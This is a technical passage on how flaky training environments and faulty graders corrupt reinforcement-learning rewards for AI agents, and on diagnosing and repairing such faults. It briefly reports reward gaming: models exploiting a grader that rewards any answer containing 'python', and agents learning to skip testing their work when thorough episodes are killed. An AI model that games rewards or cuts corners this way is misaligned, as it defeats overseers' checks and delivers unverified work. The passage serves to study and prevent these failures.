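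Reference runs don't use the model, so doing 59 of them takes only environment time. For a large collection, a team can start with three runs per task and do the rest only for tasks that pass. Some faults, such as a service that fails to start, affect every task in the same application. For these faults, three clean runs on each of 100 tasks in one application count as 300 runs and rule out a failure rate of 1%.

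The calculation holds only for the conditions tested. Fifty-nine runs of two minutes each, on one idle machine, will miss a fault that appears after half an hour or when the host is busy. The team should spread the runs over different machines and times of day, and add pauses to some so that they last as long as a real episode. If a run fails, the team should find the cause and restart the count, because repeating a test until it passes hides the fault. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, 2026) provides 1,115 flaky tests for practice, with scripts that reproduce each failure and logs of passing and failing runs.

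### What false failures do to training

Suppose faults in the environment independently cause 10% of correct episodes to be marked as failures. The probability that a group of eight correct episodes gets eight correct rewards is then 0.9⁸, or 43%, so 57% of such groups contain at least one false failure. If an overloaded machine makes all eight fail at once, the group gives no training signal, which does less harm than false failures in only some of the episodes.

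If all eight episodes in a group are correct and pass, the group leaves the model unchanged. If one is falsely marked as a failure, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The seven other episodes each get an advantage of about +0.4, while the false failure gets −2.6, so the strongest push in the group is against correct work.

The errors that environment faults introduce into training mostly cancel over many groups of episodes if the faults are random, but not if they depend on what the agent does. An agent that runs the full test suite uses more memory and takes longer than one that submits immediately. If the host kills episodes that use too much memory or time, the agent learns to stop testing its work.

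*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, most of them on mathematics and short programs, similarly concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model can learn to trigger are far worse. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the reversals, though another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. When a grader wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

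Flaky environments tend to corrupt individual rewards, which harms training more than reversing a whole group's rewards together. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that reversing up to 15% of rewards a whole group at a time kept the best result within 2 points of clean training, while reversing 10% of rewards individually lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that a single wrong reward creates a false contrast in a group whose rewards should all be equal, whereas reversing all of them keeps them equal.

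Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine both kinds of mistake into one number:

J = 1 − (share of correct episodes that fail) − (share of wrong episodes that pass)

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. The grader in the example above, with 10% false failures and no false passes, has a J of 0.9. Gupta and Joshi's theory of group-relative training predicts that the model still learns while J is above zero, only more slowly, and gets worse when J is below zero. Their experiments with a small model on Python tasks showed the same turning point. But training budgets are limited, so slower learning means a lower final score. In those experiments, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes.

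A team can also correct the training updates for known error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) injected 10% false passes and 20% false failures into mathematics training, and two such corrections kept results close to those from clean rewards. These corrections need a good estimate of the error rates, but a fault that depends on the agent's behaviour has no single rate, so repairing the environment is usually better.

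Exact restoration also allows more precise training. Li and colleagues' method returns to up to four points in an episode, tries a different action at each and compares the final rewards. After equal running time on the same hardware, a model trained this way scored 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for ordinary group-relative training. In shorter runs, they replaced some of the replayed output with output from other reruns. The score fell from 36.2% to 35.6% when this affected 5% of steps, and to 34.8% when it affected 10%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller drop may be due to chance.

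### Failed episodes and invalid ones

Amazon AGI Lab asks when a team should retry an episode and when it should mark one as invalid instead of failed, but doesn't give a rule. For the shop, the answer can depend on who caused the problem:

- **Invalid:** The host machine stopped, a service never started or the grader crashed. The system retries once from the same starting state and leaves the episode out of training if that fails too.
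- **Failed:** The agent filled its own disk, deleted the database or ran out of time at a normal speed.
- **Memory kills:** The episode failed if it exceeded its own limit. It is invalid if the host ran short because of other episodes.

Leaving out invalid episodes can also distort training. If long episodes are more often invalid, the model trains on fewer examples of long, careful work. Gupta and Joshi describe a related problem with answers that hit a length limit. Penalising these answers adds noise to the reward, and leaving them out helped when the limit was short but not when it was long. The team should therefore count invalid episodes by task and length, and investigate any task or length that has unusually many.

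### Faults that repeat every time

An environment can reproduce episodes exactly and still have faults. Pandya and colleagues found several such faults in Echoverse by treating each failed episode as a test of the application, the task and the grader as well as the agent.

| Environment | Fault | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodging marketplace | The guest-count control broke bookings | Agents could complete 48% of the affected bookings | 78% |
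| Forum | Faulty pages that also loaded slowly | 0 of 37 tasks solved | 36 of 37 |
| Team chat | The grader no longer matched the data | It could grade 34% of tasks | 99% |

Pandya and colleagues say the first repair recovered 15 of 24 blocked bookings. The percentages suggest 15 of 26, but the difference doesn't matter here. In the code-hosting application, the server could already carry out an action, but the interface had no button for it.

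People testing the applications by hand could easily miss such faults. A person sets the guest count without thinking about it, while an agent that can't operate the control leaves the default value and continues. In the training logs, this appears as a set of tasks that no agent solves and that share one step. Pandya and colleagues group failures by cause because one repair can restore dozens of tasks. Training on the unrepaired version could also teach the agent to avoid a feature that works in the real product.

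The same process could be misused to make hard tasks easy. Pandya and colleagues therefore treat any repair that makes a task less demanding as a mistake, and undo it. When they can't tell whether the agent or the environment caused a failure, they prefer to repair the environment, because withholding a task does less harm than teaching the agent the wrong lesson.

Pandya and colleagues also trained one model on the lodging marketplace before two rounds of repair and another after them. The first scored 16.2% and the second 38.5%. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of repairing the application, because the tasks and the grader's reference answers changed too. For example, a task that asks for a guest count is solvable only if the marketplace can record one, so the repair created new tasks, whose correct answers came from the repaired database. Each model was also tested on its own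 version of the marketplace, so the second may have scored higher because it had learned more or because its test had fewer broken tasks. They argue that changing only one part isn't well defined in their design. But giving both models the second version's test would have separated the effect of better training from that of a better test, and they don't report doing so.
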